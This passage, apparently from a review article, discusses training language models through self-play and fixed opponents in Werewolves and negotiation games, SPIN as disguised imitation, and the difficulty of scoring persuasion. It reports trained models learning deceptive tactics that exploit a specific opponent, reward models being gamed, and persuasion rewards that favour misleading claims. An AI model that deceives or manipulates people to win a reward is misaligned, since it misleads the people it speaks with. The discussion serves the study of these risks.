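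The model that gained ten points in reasoning had received no training in following instructions. Two models that already had such training gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points, so the games may partly have taught the first model to use abilities it already had.

Negotiation is the most relevant game here, and self-play did worst at it. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on all three games won 33% of its negotiations, up from 16% before training. The version trained only on negotiation won 39%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46% without any self-play training, but at an unfamiliar game of truth and deception it won 76%, compared with 84% for the self-play model.

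### Social games against an opponent that never changes

He and colleagues tested directly whether an opponent has to adapt. One of their games was Werewolves, in which two of the six players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill. Each day the surviving players talk, then vote to execute a suspect.

The training had two stages:

1. A small language model imitated the turns of stronger models in 292 games that those models had won.
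2. It then took one seat in new games. Frozen copies of the imitator played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that never changed, played the other side. The only reward for play was whether the team won. A KL penalty kept the model near the imitator.

Training against a fixed opponent raised the model's win rate from 56.7% to 81.1% in the three training games and from 39.7% to 54.4% in three new games. With self-play instead, its win rate rose just as quickly at first, reaching 68.6%. After about 90 updates, however, the model broke down and produced text until it hit the length limit, even when the researchers restarted the training.

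He and colleagues conclude that learning from wins and losses doesn't require self-play. Their experiment supports this for the training games. The gain in new games is less certain, because a second run of the same training ended at 38.1%, slightly below the imitator. The results also don't show how the trained model would do with people, because all the players were language models.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite about fixed opponents. Their model learned to beat one and then stopped improving on reasoning problems, while self-play continued to help. The two studies measured different things, and a fixed opponent may be enough if it is much stronger than the learner and the games vary. The breakdown could also come from a fault in one version of self-play, although He and colleagues scored the two teams separately, much as Liu and colleagues did to keep training stable.

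The model learned different things on each side. When it had to find the hidden players, it voted for them 82% of the time, up from 63%. It also called for votes and pointed to evidence more often, and its win rate against an unfamiliar opponent rose from 41% to 57%. When it was hiding, its win rate against Gemma rose from 52% to 74%, but its win rate against the unfamiliar opponent stayed at 37.5%.

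This is the best evidence here that some social skills need varied or adapting opponents. Pooling evidence with teammates worked against different players, while the tricks that fooled Gemma were specific to it. The hiding model also told fewer outright lies and more often accused players it knew to be innocent, accusations the others couldn't disprove.

A program can also learn from self-play without changing its weights. In *SocialGym* (2026), the project that supplied these games, a model played itself ten times, read the records and wrote advice for later games. In the later study, similar notes written by GPT-5 raised the small model's win rate from 33% to 42%, a much smaller gain than practice produced.

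### Self-play that is really imitation

Some methods called self-play have no game to win. A popular example is SPIN, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. SPIN uses a fixed set of questions with expert answers. The previous version of the model answers each question, and training then makes the expert's answer more likely and the previous version's answer less likely.

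In SPIN, the model competes with its earlier self, but only at resembling the experts. Suppose experts give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and B is better. SPIN pushes the model towards those proportions, and once it matches them, its answers are indistinguishable from the experts' and it has nothing more to learn. A model rewarded for good results would move towards B. Li and colleagues show mathematically that SPIN reduces a statistical distance between the model and the experts, so the limits of imitation apply to it.

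Related methods replace the expert answers with a judge, often another language model, that picks the better of two responses. The program can then outperform the people who wrote the original answers. But it learns to produce the responses the judge picks, so it is again subject to the limit that Silver and Sutton described.

### Why social skill is hard to train by self-play

Social skill has no agreed score equivalent to winning a game of chess. A persuasive conversation might change what someone says a minute later, what they believe next year or what they do, and these outcomes can conflict. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and actions to test whether one predicts the other. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective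 at getting people to act politically.

A poor choice of score could also teach a program to mislead. In the debate experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. Rewarding a program for changing opinions would therefore do little to encourage truthfulness. The program would score higher, but most people wouldn't call that an improvement in social skill.

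Training a program to persuade copies of itself causes a different problem, which conventions also cause in games with partners. The program learns what persuades the copy, which may not persuade people. Suppose a phrase convinces the copy 80% of the time and people 5% of the time. Self-play would teach the program to use the phrase constantly, and its measured success would rise as it became less persuasive to people.

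The Werewolves players may have developed habits of this kind even against a fixed opponent. After training, 43% of their speeches were near copies of earlier ones, compared with 19% before. Another language model, acting as a judge, rated them less believable. Imitating people first and adding a KL penalty limited such drift in Diplomacy but didn't prevent it here.

Practising with real people would solve the problem of copies, but it would be slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. The same number of 14-minute conversations would take more than a million hours and cost about £14 million at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their listeners. A large AI company could afford that, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

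Waiting for the result is the harder part. The winner of a Go game is known as soon as the game ends, whereas training a program on lasting changes of opinion might mean waiting months after each round of conversations. Rewarding the immediate change would be much faster, but most of that change disappears.
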